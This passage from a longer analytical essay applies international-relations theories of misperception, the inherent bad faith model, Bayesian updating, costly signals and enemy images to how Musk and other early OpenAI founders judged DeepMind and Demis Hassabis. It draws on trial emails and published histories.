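He made a more specific criticism that year in an email to colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company. He worried that OpenAI was not on a path to catch up and that setting it up as a nonprofit might have been a mistake, because the staff felt less urgency. OpenAI's leaders also came to think that the nonprofit was holding them back, but the reason they gave in a March 2019 draft announcement was that they had been unable to raise enough money.

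### Karpathy's case that OpenAI could not catch up

Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since joined Tesla, sent Musk conference figures on 31 January 2018 and warned him that they were an imperfect measure, since some companies cared less about publishing. The count also included rejected papers, and it reflects the size of Google's research staff more than who was closest to AGI. Musk mentioned none of these limitations when he told OpenAI that it was certain to fail.

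Late that night Karpathy sent Musk a more careful argument, based on money:

- DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing, and might now be spending twice that. Google's parent company had earned about $20 billion in 2016, so it could easily afford this even if DeepMind earned nothing.
- Computing power was necessary for AGI and might even be sufficient. The main algorithms had changed little since the 1990s, and progress came mostly from larger systems.
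- OpenAI could not raise enough money in its existing form to compete. By publishing its research it might even be helping Google, which could copy any new idea and apply it on a larger scale.
- Becoming a for-profit company would probably attract a lot of investment. But building a product would take a long time and distract the researchers, and investors might push the company in the wrong direction.
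- The most promising option was to attach OpenAI to Tesla. OpenAI could help Tesla achieve full self-driving in two or three years, and the extra car sales would pay for AI research.

Karpathy could see no other way to reach "sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade". Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman and told them Karpathy was "exactly right".

Karpathy was right that Google had far more money and computers, and that OpenAI would have to change how it raised funds. He was also right about copying, but OpenAI could also copy Google. ChatGPT is based on the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in a 2017 paper.

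He was wrong that only Tesla could provide the money. Microsoft began investing the following year and received a 27% stake when OpenAI completed its conversion to a more conventional company in October 2025 (Fortune, 2026). By the 2026 trial, with almost two years of his decade left, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, more than the $800 billion Karpathy had cited for Google. OpenAI had clearly found the capital to compete, though a valuation is not the same as sustainable income. Tesla, meanwhile, did not achieve full self-driving by early 2021.

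This error was more about Microsoft than about Google. Karpathy doubted that OpenAI would fit in at Apple or Amazon and did not mention Microsoft. Musk had more reason to think of it, because in September 2016 Microsoft had offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. Musk said the terms, which required OpenAI to promote Microsoft's products, made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the requirement.

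Theories of international relations might have suggested who would fund a competitor to Google. Jervis observes that states usually resist a power that is becoming dominant, and that leading powers often underestimate how strong that resistance will be. Nadella testified that Microsoft had followed DeepMind's work and was "waiting to see how we could also participate". Google's lead may therefore have made Microsoft more willing to back a competitor, although Nadella was recalling events from about ten years earlier.

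Karpathy and Musk also had an interest in the conclusion, since Karpathy worked for Tesla and Musk ran it. Jervis advises decision-makers to be suspicious when largely unrelated beliefs all favour the same policy. In Finland in 1939, people who thought that giving the Soviet Union a military base would be disastrous also tended to think that the Soviets would back down if Finland refused. Those who thought the base would do little harm expected the Soviets to fight for it. Karpathy similarly thought that a for-profit OpenAI would be slow to build a product, that Apple and Amazon were unsuitable, and that self-driving cars were only a few years away. Each of these beliefs was plausible, but they concerned separate matters and all favoured Tesla.

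### Musk's verdicts at the end of 2018

Digitpatrox reports that by November 2018 Musk had "lost confidence" that OpenAI could be an effective counterweight to DeepMind. He hoped that Tesla had at least a "dark horse chance to keep Google honest". On 26 December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. He added that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed billions a year immediately.

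In PC Gamer's version of this email, which includes the name OpenAI had blacked out, Musk wrote that humanity's future was in the hands of "Demis". Of the eleven founding-era messages counted earlier, this one therefore concerns a person rather than a firm. Digitpatrox also identifies Hassabis as the correspondent who warned Musk in January 2016 about the dangers of open research.

Musk gave OpenAI a 0% chance of staying relevant without a dramatic change in its resources. OpenAI's later success doesn't refute that forecast, because its resources did change dramatically and nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. He was right that it would need billions of dollars. But a few days later he dropped the condition and wrote that OpenAI would "only get further behind", which was wrong. ChatGPT appeared less than four years later, and by late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had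 models among the best in the world.

Musk had some evidence that might have made him less certain. On 17 December, nine days before Musk gave OpenAI no chance, Altman sent him an update. Altman wrote that OpenAI was making fast progress on language and that he hoped it could produce "short stories and a good dialogue bot" in the next year. He was also working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. Musk replied "Sounds good" five minutes later. In his email of 26 December, Musk linked to a newspaper article about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for playing chess and other games.

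Musk already thought DeepMind was winning, and he seems to have fitted the news to that belief. He cited the news that supported it and not the news that might have counted against it. The line about language stands out in hindsight, but Altman mentioned it among plans for video games and robot hands, whereas AlphaZero was an achievement anyone could see. A reasonable person with the same information might also have bet on DeepMind, though not with 100% confidence.

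The table scores each judgement as it was worded.

| Date | Judgement | What followed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Musk: DeepMind's chance of success will probably pass 10% in two or three years | No success in that time | Cannot be refuted |
| 2016 | Musk: DeepMind is in the Super Bowl and OpenAI in the Puppy Bowl | Later estimates showed a huge gap in computing | Sound |
| January 2018 | Musk: OpenAI will fail relative to Google without dramatic action | OpenAI changed its structure and raised much more money | Cannot be refuted |
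| January 2018 | Karpathy: OpenAI's existing funding model cannot compete with Google's money | OpenAI replaced the model in 2019 | Sound |
| January 2018 | Karpathy: only Tesla offers a route to Google-scale capital within a decade | Microsoft and other investors provided the money | Wrong |
| December 2018 | Musk: OpenAI has a 0% chance of relevance without a dramatic change | Its resources changed dramatically | Cannot be refuted |
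| A few days later | Musk: OpenAI will only get further behind | OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 | Wrong |

The founders saw their main rival's existing strength fairly accurately, and both judgements scored as wrong were predictions. These count as misperceptions under Jervis's broader definition but not under Levy's. The mistake was to assume that Google's 2018 advantage would last because OpenAI would never find a comparable source of money.

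At least one person at OpenAI may instead have underestimated a rival. PC Gamer quotes an undated note, which it attributes to Altman, predicting that a competitor would "never do that much that's interesting". The magazine supplied DeepMind's name in brackets, so the target is uncertain. If the note was about DeepMind, it was a serious underestimate, because Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on predicting protein structures.

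## The inherent bad faith model, tested on Musk's view of Hassabis

OpenAI's later success showed that Musk had been wrong about its prospects. No event could disprove his view of Hassabis's motives as clearly, because a suspicious observer can make almost anything a rival does fit the suspicion. Such an observer sees a threat as confirmation and a friendly offer as a trick or a sign that the rival is in trouble.

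In political science, an inherent bad faith model is a belief that a rival is hostile by nature, which leads the person who holds it to explain away even friendly acts. Musk could have had a low opinion of Hassabis without holding such a model, if he was still ready to change his mind. Showing that he held one would require knowing how he interpreted evidence that Hassabis meant well.

### Holsti's study of John Foster Dulles

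The inherent bad faith model comes from *The belief system and national images* (Holsti, 1962), a study of how John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, saw the Soviet Union. Holsti took the phrase "inherent bad faith" from Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, who had criticised American officials for assuming that communists always acted in bad faith.

Holsti collected 434 documents, including speeches, press conferences and testimony to Congress. He broke what Dulles said about the Soviet Union into 3,584 short assertions and scored each for direction and strength. The assertions fell into four groups:

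| Variable | Scale | Assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet policy | Friendly to hostile | 2,246 |
| Soviet capabilities | Strong to weak | 732 |
| Soviet success | Succeeding to failing | 290 |
| General evaluation | Good to bad | 316 |

He then averaged the scores over six-month periods and checked which rose and fell together. In periods when Dulles described Soviet policy as less hostile, he also described the Soviet Union as weaker and less successful. Both correlations were above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. But the correlation between how hostile he considered Soviet policy and his general evaluation of the Soviet Union was close to zero. When Dulles saw the Soviets behave better, he attributed this to weakness and did not think better of them.

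In May 1956, for example, the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Dulles treated even this as bad news. He suggested that the Soviets needed the workers, and told reporters he would rather have the men on guard duty than making atomic bombs.

Someone who believes a rival makes concessions only because it is weak has reason to keep up the pressure. A rival that wants to settle the dispute then gets nothing for its concessions and may stop making them.

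The statistics are less solid than they look. Dulles's time in office gave Holsti only twelve six-month periods. With so few, a measured correlation near zero is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.55 to 0.6. Holsti also tried three-month periods, which doubled the number of data points, and found the same contrast, but weaker. Also, if Dulles's general evaluation was always close to the bottom of the scale, it could not vary much, and a score that hardly varies will seldom correlate with anything. This lack of variation might be just what Holsti meant by a fixed belief, or his scale might have been too coarse to pick up small changes.

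### Did Dulles believe what he said?

Dulles had reasons to sound harsher in public than he was. He needed Congress to pay for the armed forces and the allies to stay together, and saying that the Soviets were mellowing would not have helped with either. In his speeches, according to American Heritage's *Which Way America*, he came across as one-dimensional and unbending in his opposition to "atheistic communism". Some critics at the time took this public image for the real Dulles and argued that his anticommunism blinded him to changes in the Soviet world.

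*The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles* examines Dulles's public statements about the Soviet "peace offensive" after Stalin's death, Soviet disarmament efforts, and his own brinkmanship. On each subject, he tended to credit his own efforts for good outcomes and blame bad ones on things outside his control. Such an argument is "self-sealing" because its advocate can turn any objection into support for it. But a politician can argue this way in public while having doubts in private, so the pattern is better evidence of his rhetoric than of his beliefs.

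The private evidence is mixed. In a closed discussion of an intelligence estimate, Dulles told colleagues that Soviet behaviour had improved and that the Soviets might eventually become more civilised. He wondered whether the United States should want to prevent the improvement, and he was still sure that the Soviets' ultimate intentions were bad. These remarks are more nuanced than his speeches, but they fit the pattern Holsti described, because Dulles thought better of Soviet conduct without changing his opinion of Soviet motives.

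Ullrich, in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, found that Eisenhower and Dulles did change their perceptions of the Soviet Union and its ideology, but it took them until 1956, about three years after Stalin's death in March 1953. If Ullrich is right, their beliefs were slow to change but not immovable, and Holsti's most famous example only partly fits his model.

In *The "Inherent Bad Faith Model" Reconsidered* (1981), Douglas Stuart and Harvey Starr compared Dulles with President John F. Kennedy and with Kissinger, who had by then been secretary of state himself. Neither fitted the model as closely as Dulles did. All three faced a Soviet Union with the same kind of government, so the differences probably came partly from the men themselves, although Soviet behaviour also changed between the 1950s and the 1970s.

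Musk's case has one advantage over Dulles's, because much of the evidence about him is private correspondence, which he had less reason to write for effect. But there is far too little of it to score and correlate.

### When evidence cannot change a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, helps to separate a closed mind from a merely suspicious one. It is easiest to use with odds. If an observer thinks there is an 80% chance that a rival is hostile, the odds are 4 to 1. After the rival does something, the observer multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio:

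likelihood ratio = (probability that a hostile rival would do this) ÷ (probability that a benign rival would do this)

Suppose the rival makes a friendly gesture. The observer thinks a benign rival would do so 90% of the time and a hostile one 30% of the time. The ratio is one third, so the odds that the rival is hostile fall from 4:1 to 4:3, and the probability drops from 80% to 57%. Now suppose the observer thinks a hostile rival would be just as likely as a benign one to make the gesture, as a trick or out of weakness. The ratio is then 1, and the probability stays at 80%.

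The table shows the probability of hostility after several such gestures, assuming that each is independent of the others.

| Friendly acts | Starts at 80%, ratio 1/3 | Starts at 99%, ratio 1/3 | Starts at 80%, ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 99% | 80% |
| 1 | 57% | 97% | 80% |
| 2 | 31% | 92% | 80% |
| 3 | 13% | 79% | 80% |
| 4 | 5% | 55% | 80% |
| 5 | 2% | 29% | 80% |

The observer who starts at 99% looks the most stubborn at first but changes their mind after five friendly acts. The observer with a ratio of 1 starts out less suspicious but never changes their mind. The strength of a suspicion is therefore a poor guide to whether someone holds an inherent bad faith model, especially when we have seen them react to only one or two events.

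A ratio of 1 is not always a mistake. Jervis calls people "irrational" only when they act under pressures they would not accept as legitimate if they were aware of them. Someone who dismisses a friendly gesture because they dislike the rival is irrational in this sense, but someone who dismisses it after considering how a hostile rival would behave is not.

Holsti's result could come from careful reasoning. Suppose Dulles gave a 70% chance that the Soviet Union was hostile and strong, 28% that it was hostile and weak, and 2% that it was benign. Suppose he also expected a friendly act 20% of the time from a strong enemy and 80% of the time in the other two cases. After one such act, Bayes' rule would put the chances at 37% for hostile and strong, 59% for hostile and weak, and 4% for benign. The probability he gave to a weak enemy would have more than doubled, and he would still be 96% sure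 that the Soviets were hostile. This is roughly what Holsti observed. If Dulles made a mistake, he either started too low at 2% or failed to notice that the chance of a benign Soviet Union should have grown as friendly acts accumulated.

A better way to catch someone reasoning badly is to look at how they respond to unfriendly acts too. If a hostile and a benign rival are equally likely to be friendly on a given occasion, they are also equally likely to be unfriendly, so neither kind of behaviour is informative. An observer who learns nothing from friendliness but becomes more suspicious after every unfriendly act is therefore inconsistent, and their suspicion can only rise, whatever the rival is like. If a rival is unfriendly half the time, and each unfriendly act would raise the observer's suspicion from 80% to 90%, each friendly act should lower it to 70%.

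### Cheap and costly signals

Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who uses game theory, defends the suspicious observer. He argues in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that a government should give little weight to friendly words, because a hostile government would say them too. It should give weight to acts that a hostile government would be unwilling to take. Mikhail Gorbachev's unilateral troop cuts at the end of the 1980s are an example, since a leader who planned to attack Western Europe would have needed those troops.

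A peaceful speech might have a likelihood ratio close to 1. But suppose a benign government would make a large troop cut half the time and a hostile one only 5% of the time. The ratio for the cut is then one tenth, and a single cut would lower an 80% suspicion of hostility to 29%.

A gesture is good evidence of peaceful intentions only if a hostile rival would lose more by making it than a peaceful one would. A lavish state visit is weak evidence because it is equally expensive for both. Dulles's response to the 1956 troop cut is therefore more defensible than it first appears. If he thought that nuclear weapons were replacing large armies, he had reason to believe that a hostile Soviet Union would lose little by sending soldiers to factories.

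Suspicion can also be correct. Jervis, in *Psychology and Security*, acknowledges that a more conciliatory American policy might not have ended the Cold War any sooner. Kydd's argument gives good reason to distrust reassurances, but a suspicious person who relies on it must also say what would reassure them. Dulles could not have done this if no Soviet concession would have satisfied him. The questions about Musk are what Hassabis could have done to earn his trust, and whether Hassabis did it.

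### "Is Demis Hassabis evil?"

Musk did not always distrust Hassabis. He invested in DeepMind, and according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's DeepMind history, *The Infinity Machine*, he recognised Hassabis's ability early on. His boasts to Page about the investment may even have helped to interest Google in buying the company. He turned against Hassabis in 2014, after trying to buy DeepMind himself and losing to Google.

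Mallaby thinks Musk was bitter about losing and wanted nobody to build AI if he couldn't. This may be right, but Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Hassabis, whom Musk had attacked, may have influenced Mallaby's account of Musk's motives. Musk also had a respectable reason to change his mind in 2014. DeepMind, once a small independent company, had become part of Google, and Musk thought Page was careless about the risks of AI.

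Mallaby's book also reports the most striking accusation, in which Musk denounced Hassabis as an "evil genius" and cited a computer game called *Evil Genius* as evidence. Elixir Studios, the company Hassabis founded in 1998, released the game in 2004. The player runs the lair of a villain from a James Bond film, according to Neuron Makers.

The game is worthless as evidence about Hassabis's character. Plenty of harmless people make games about villains, and a man who wanted to rule the world would have no particular reason to advertise it, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. If Musk was serious, he was treating a meaningless coincidence as confirmation of what he already believed. But he may well have been joking, which would still suggest a low opinion of Hassabis but wouldn't be evidence of how Musk weighed evidence.

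Brockman's testimony is more direct. According to The Verge's trial coverage, reposted by Digitpatrox, he described a dinner about AI with Musk and Altman where the first thing he remembered Musk asking was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" He also said that Musk brought up Hassabis "many, many times" in OpenAI's early years and was "fixated" on him.

Brockman was a defendant with a fortune at stake, and jurors might have trusted Musk less if they saw him as obsessed with a rival. Brockman was also recalling a dinner from about ten years earlier. But Musk's emails from 2016 and 2018 confirm that he often thought about DeepMind and sometimes about Hassabis personally, so Brockman's general account is believable even if the exact words are uncertain.

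If Musk did ask the question, it is ambiguous. He may have wanted to know the answer. Someone already convinced that Hassabis was evil would have had less need to ask, unless he was testing whether his guests agreed. The word "evil" does show that he was wondering about Hassabis's character and not only about Google's resources.

### Zilis's plea and the rumours from London

The strongest language in the exhibits comes from Zilis, not Musk. On 16 February 2018 she wrote to him that there was "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Hassabis down. In the longer version that PC Gamer quotes, she called this the only "non-negotiable" good action she could see. She told Musk he did not realise how much he could influence Hassabis "directly or otherwise", and that it would be irresponsible not to find a way to "slow or alter his path".

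Musk answered that they should talk by phone that evening and added, "I doubt I could do so in a meaningful way." Zilis replied that she would sleep better for having tried. The exhibits don't include what either of them said on the phone or any explanation of what "otherwise" meant. It could have covered anything from hiring away DeepMind's researchers to lobbying governments.

Zilis clearly regarded Hassabis as dangerous, but she did not necessarily think he was hostile by nature. She hoped Musk might influence him directly, which would make little sense if she believed nothing could change his aims. She may have thought he was well-meaning but reckless, or too far ahead.

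Musk said that he probably could not slow Hassabis, not that doing so would be wrong or unnecessary. Someone who believed that Hassabis was evil could have given the same answer, so it is only weak evidence that Musk was less alarmed than Zilis. It does show that he did not eagerly accept the suggestion.

Zilis also passed on rumours about DeepMind, some from Altman. She wrote that some people there used private messages on Twitter because they did not trust Hassabis "not to spy on their email and gchat". She said members of an "inner group" met in a London coffee shop without their phones so they could talk away from him.

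These rumours are at best third-hand. Musk heard them from Zilis, who had heard them from Altman and others, who presumably had heard them from someone at DeepMind. Altman was competing with DeepMind for staff, so he had an interest in stories about unhappy employees. Even if the meetings took place, they would show that some employees feared surveillance, not that Hassabis was spying on anyone.

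Rumours like these can badly mislead someone who already has a low opinion of their subject. A person who believed Hassabis was decent would probably have asked who had seen the spying, while one who thought he was a would-be dictator would find the story plausible. That person might later count the rumour as further evidence against Hassabis, even though the original suspicion had helped make it believable. The exhibits do not show whether Musk reasoned this way, because there is no record of what he thought of the rumours.

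### Hassabis's warning of January 2016

A proper test of the model requires a case in which Hassabis did something apparently well-meant and Musk had to interpret it. The best one is an email Hassabis sent Musk on 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the full text from the trial record.

Hassabis began by wishing Musk's family a happy new year and congratulating him on the rocket landing. He then said that open-sourcing AI, which OpenAI's founders had been praising in interviews, would not "magically solve the safety problem" and was "actually very dangerous". He linked to *Should AI Be Open?*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

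Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues six minutes later without comment. Sutskever replied within the hour that the post was about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves so quickly that nobody has time to correct mistakes. If that happened, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help any unscrupulous person who had enough computers build an unsafe AI.

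Sutskever did not dispute this. He expected OpenAI to become "less open" as its research advanced. He explained that its name was a promise to spread the benefits of AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing was right in the short and perhaps medium term, because it helped with recruiting. Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later, according to the timestamps in VentureBeat's *OpenAI intends to move to dismiss all claims of Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2024).

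This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the model. Hassabis ran the laboratory that OpenAI's founders most wanted to beat, and he was asking them to reconsider something that helped them recruit. Someone who assumed bad faith would probably have said he was trying to protect his lead, but nobody did so in the emails. Sutskever considered the argument on its merits and granted much of it, and Musk agreed with Sutskever.

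But Musk's agreement was one word, and he sent it to Sutskever, not Hassabis. People can accept an argument without thinking better of whoever made it. Seven weeks later Musk wrote to Brockman about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", so the warning does not seem to have reassured him about the company.

Kydd would not have expected it to. Hassabis gave up nothing by sending the email, and he had a reason to discourage open-sourcing whether he was worried about safety or only wanted to protect Google's lead. Google's commercial interest in the matter became clearer a few months later. According to Digitpatrox, Brockman told Musk that Google's "policy people" wanted to talk because they feared OpenAI would turn the public against closed-source AI. Musk was keen to know exactly who had called.

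OpenAI also had its own reason to publish the exchange in March 2024, because Musk had just sued it for, among other things, becoming a closed company. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) took the exchange as evidence that Musk had agreed to OpenAI becoming less open. The exchange is better evidence of that agreement than of what he thought about Hassabis.

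Comparing friendly and unfriendly acts gives a slightly different result. Musk left a dinner with Hassabis extremely alarmed, judging by his 2016 email, and the friendly warning did not visibly change his opinion. If he regularly reacted like this, his suspicion could only have grown. But two events are too few to establish a pattern, and DeepMind's progress may have alarmed him at the dinner, rather than anything Hassabis revealed about his aims.

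Holsti found that Dulles explained Soviet friendliness as weakness. In the released emails, Musk never explains away a friendly act by Hassabis as weakness or as a trick. He consistently thought that DeepMind was strong, and wrote in February 2016 that it ought to be making progress "given the talent level over there". He had a dark view of Hassabis for several years, but there is little evidence that he closed his mind to a better one.

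### What Hassabis wanted

Musk's suspicion might also have been justified. His phrase about "one mind" to rule the world probably referred to Hassabis's belief that the safest way to build very powerful AI was for the best researchers to work together on a single project. Mallaby writes that Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre, a little like the Manhattan Project.

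Mallaby calls this a "singleton" scenario, which can be confusing because the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word for a world with a single decision-making body at the highest level, such as a dictator, a machine or a democratic world government. A single research project is much more modest. Its purpose was to avoid a race, since developers who are not competing have less reason to cut corners.

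A single project could still lead to a single ruler, because if it succeeded, whoever controlled it would have an enormous advantage and no competitor to restrain them. Musk was therefore right to worry about the plan even if Hassabis had the best intentions, and the worry would have been just as reasonable if Musk had been in charge.

Hassabis also had large ambitions for himself. According to the *Book review*, he wanted to surpass Newton and Einstein in understanding the universe, and he identified with Ender Wiggin, the boy in a science fiction novel who commands humanity's fleet against an alien species. A critic could conclude that he expected to decide the fate of the world. But David Silver, who worked with him at DeepMind, believed Hassabis was sincerely horrified by the idea of manipulating people, though Silver also thought Hassabis's charisma made manipulation hard to avoid.

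Costly signals are more useful here than anything Hassabis said about himself. In 2014 he turned down Facebook, which had offered more money than Google. The *Book review* says he did so because he thought Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, did not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing, and because Google had credibly promised him enough computing power. An ambitious man with no interest in safety could have made the same choice, so it does not show that Hassabis put safety first.

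The conditions of the sale are better evidence. DeepMind's founders obtained a promise that Google would not use their technology for military purposes, and Google agreed to set up an ethics board. Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine *1843* in 2019 that a separate agreement gave this board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. Someone who wanted Google to dominate the world would not have asked for these terms, but someone who wanted to dominate it himself might have, if he expected the board to do as he wished. What the terms show about Hassabis's motives therefore depends greatly on who sat on the board and whether they could overrule him.

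The board achieved little. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting at SpaceX in 2015, and Mallaby writes that Hassabis felt they had double-crossed him by using what they heard there to help start OpenAI. Hassabis had invited two powerful outsiders to hear his plans, which a man with sinister aims would probably have avoided. If Mallaby's account is accurate, the invitation was riskier for Hassabis than the email of January 2016, and so a stronger signal of good faith, but Musk still helped found a competitor.

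DeepMind's leaders then spent years trying to gain more independence from Google, until Google ended the talks in spring 2021. The Wall Street Journal reported that May that they had sought a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Musk and Altman had said something very similar when they founded OpenAI. The negotiations were private, so Musk may not have known about them at the time, in which case he was not ignoring this evidence.

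The attempt is evidence against the charge that Hassabis wanted Google to control AGI. It is weaker evidence against the charge that he wanted to control it himself, because a would-be dictator would also want to escape his parent company. The founders' stated reason and their choice of a nonprofit structure make that motive less likely. Ruling it out would require knowing whether anyone could have dismissed Hassabis under the new structure.

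Musk was right that Hassabis favoured a single project and that DeepMind's success could leave one company with too much power. The accusation of spying rests on rumour, and nothing in the exhibits or in the quoted parts of Mallaby's book supports the claim that Hassabis was evil.

Musk may also have exaggerated how much power Hassabis had. In December 2018 he wrote that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands. But Hassabis failed to win independence from Google, and around 2017 he was at odds with its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who was more interested in the near future. In the summer of 2026 Google reorganised its AI division, making Hassabis chairman of DeepMind and giving the job of running it to someone else, as The Verge's *Does Google even want to win at AI?* discusses. Google kept the laboratory, its computers and its models.

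## Images of the enemy and the fear of an AGI dictator

Musk thought Hassabis might decide the future of humanity, though he may not have known how much control Google kept over Hassabis. People who lack information about a rival often fill the gaps with a general idea of what such rivals are like. One such idea is the enemy image, a simplified picture of the rival as hostile, capable and unified. Someone who holds this image and learns only that a company is rich and ambitious may assume that it is also ruthless, that its employees all want the same thing, and that its leaders planned everything it does.

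The inherent bad faith model is narrower than an enemy image, because it is only a rule for handling contrary evidence. A person with an enemy image forms beliefs about an opponent even without evidence, but could drop the image after one reassuring conversation. Dulles, by contrast, remained sure of Soviet hostility even when he thought the Soviet Union was weak, which does not fit the image of a capable enemy.

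The two therefore need different tests. Confident beliefs about a rival, held without good reason, are evidence of an enemy image.

### From national images to image theory

The economist Kenneth Boulding brought the idea of images into the study of international relations. Boulding (1959) argued in *National Images and International Systems* that leaders respond to their image of a situation rather than to the facts. They may revise a wrong image when events disappoint them, but they act on it until then. Holsti started from the same idea in his study of Dulles.

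Boulding thought that the most important parts of a nation's image of another were how friendly or hostile it seemed and how strong it was. He imagined a table that scored each nation's feelings towards every other from −5 (very hostile) to 5 (very friendly). He expected the two scores for any pair of nations to become similar over time, because unreturned feelings seldom last. A nation that meets constant hostility may eventually win the other over, but more often it becomes hostile too.

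He noticed that most nations think their enemies are more hostile to them than they are to their enemies. Suppose two nations each accurately rate their own feelings toward the other at −2 but believe the other's are at −4. Each overestimates the other's hostility and thinks it is the more reasonable of the two.

Urie Bronfenbrenner, a Moscow-born American psychologist, travelled around the Soviet Union in the summer of 1960 and talked to strangers in Russian. In *The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations* (1961), he reported that their picture of the United States was much like the American picture of the Soviet Union. People in each country thought that the other government was aggressive and untrustworthy, that it exploited and deceived its own citizens, that most of those citizens did not really support it, and that its policies were close to madness.

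Bronfenbrenner also described American schoolchildren looking at photographs of Russian roads lined with young trees. When their teacher asked why the Russians had planted the trees, one child suggested that they stopped people from seeing what was beyond the road, and another that planting them made work for prisoners. The children thought American roads had trees for shade and to keep down the dust. They knew nothing about the Russian trees, so they had to rely on their idea of Russia.

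A mirror image exists when two rivals each see themselves as defensive and the other as aggressive. They need not both be wrong. One of them may really be aggressive, but an observer who knew only what each side believed could not tell which.

The political scientists Richard Cottam and Richard Herrmann considered "enemy" one of several standard images. In their image theory, a person's image of the other side depends on three judgements: whether it is a threat or an opportunity, how powerful it is, and how its culture compares with their own. The textbook *Introduction to Political Psychology* likens these images to the categories people use for social groups they do not belong to. Researchers' lists vary slightly, but the main images are as follows.

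| Image | Threat or opportunity | Relative power | Relative cultural standing | Typical picture of the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | Threat | Similar | Similar | Aggressive, calculating and tightly led |
| Imperialist | Threat | Greater | Higher | Arrogant, exploitative and bent on domination |
| Barbarian | Threat | Greater | Lower | Violent and unreasonable |
| Rogue | Threat | Less | Lower | Irresponsible and in need of discipline |
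| Degenerate | Opportunity | Similar or greater | Lower | Rich but weak-willed and in decline |
| Colony | Opportunity | Less | Lower | Childlike and in need of guidance |
| Ally | Opportunity to cooperate | Similar | Similar | Well-meaning and trustworthy |

### How well the theory has done in tests

Herrmann, Voss and colleagues (1997), in *Images in International Relations*, ran experiments on four of these images: enemy, ally, colony and degenerate. They tested whether the parts of each image go together, whether the whole image changes how people interpret new information, and whether people's beliefs and feelings about another country predict which policy they choose towards it. The parts of three of the images did go together, even among participants with little experience analysing foreign affairs. For the enemy image, beliefs and feelings together predicted which policy people chose.

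The result supports the claim that when people link the parts of an image in their minds, learning one part leads them to infer the rest. But the parts of one of the four images were not linked as the theory predicted, so the typology is not equally reliable for all four.

Another experiment, *Images and policy preferences* (1997), placed people in a simulated international conflict and varied what they believed about the two sides' history. Those who believed the relationship had been hostile thought worse of their opponents and chose more aggressive policies. In three later experiments, psychologists asked participants to imagine belonging to a group and varied its relations with another group. In the first two, a description of the groups' goals, power and status was enough to produce the predicted images.

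The drawback of made-up countries and groups is that participants know only what the experimenter tells them. Castano, Bonacossa and Gries (2016) used a real country instead in *National Images as Integrated Schemas*. They paired it with adjectives suited to an ally, an enemy or a dependent, flashed too briefly for participants to notice. Participants then rated the country in line with the adjectives, and in a second experiment these ratings helped explain which foreign policies they preferred. Other psychologists have failed to reproduce many results from this kind of subliminal priming, so this one deserves some caution.

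None of these experiments included the imperialist image. The best evidence on how people see a stronger rival comes from surveys. In early 2002, Glick, Fiske and colleagues questioned 5,109 people in 11 countries, nearly all students, about the United States (*Anti-American Sentiment and America's Perceived Intent to Dominate*). On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated the American government, on average, 3.64 for competence, 3.92 for arrogance and 2.41 for warmth. Those who thought the United States wanted to dominate other countries rated it colder and more arrogant, but not less competent.

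This was a correlation, so it is unclear which belief came first. People may have disliked the United States and then concluded that it wanted to dominate. The image also depends on the observer. In a survey of 145 Lebanese people, respondents were more likely to see the United States as a barbarian than as an imperialist or an enemy, because they thought it was powerful but culturally inferior.

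### OpenAI's early picture of DeepMind

OpenAI's founders thought DeepMind was stronger. On the day they announced the laboratory in December 2015, Musk told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" by organisations they knew well. A laboratory's cultural standing is probably closest to its scientific reputation, and Musk thought highly of the talent at DeepMind. He also thought its leaders had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In image theory, a threatening rival with greater power and high cultural standing is an imperialist rather than an enemy.

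The survey respondents who saw the United States as domineering still considered it competent, and Musk likewise never doubted DeepMind's competence. He and his colleagues also claimed a moral advantage. Musk told the staff that "we have right on our side". Altman reported that people at OpenAI were saying "bring on the deepmind offers", because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side.

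According to image theorists, people try to contain an enemy of similar strength but resist an imperialist or try to become independent of it. OpenAI's founders planned to spread AI so widely that nobody could use it to dominate others, which looks more like resistance. But a small nonprofit could hardly have contained Google, so the founders might have chosen the same plan without any image of DeepMind.

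Not all the founders described the competition this way. In November 2015 Brockman told Musk that he hoped OpenAI would enter the field "as a neutral group", and he wanted people to talk about "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". He was discussing publicity and recruitment, and neutrality would have appealed to researchers who had friends at DeepMind. Still, someone with a strong enemy image would have been less likely to consider neutrality.

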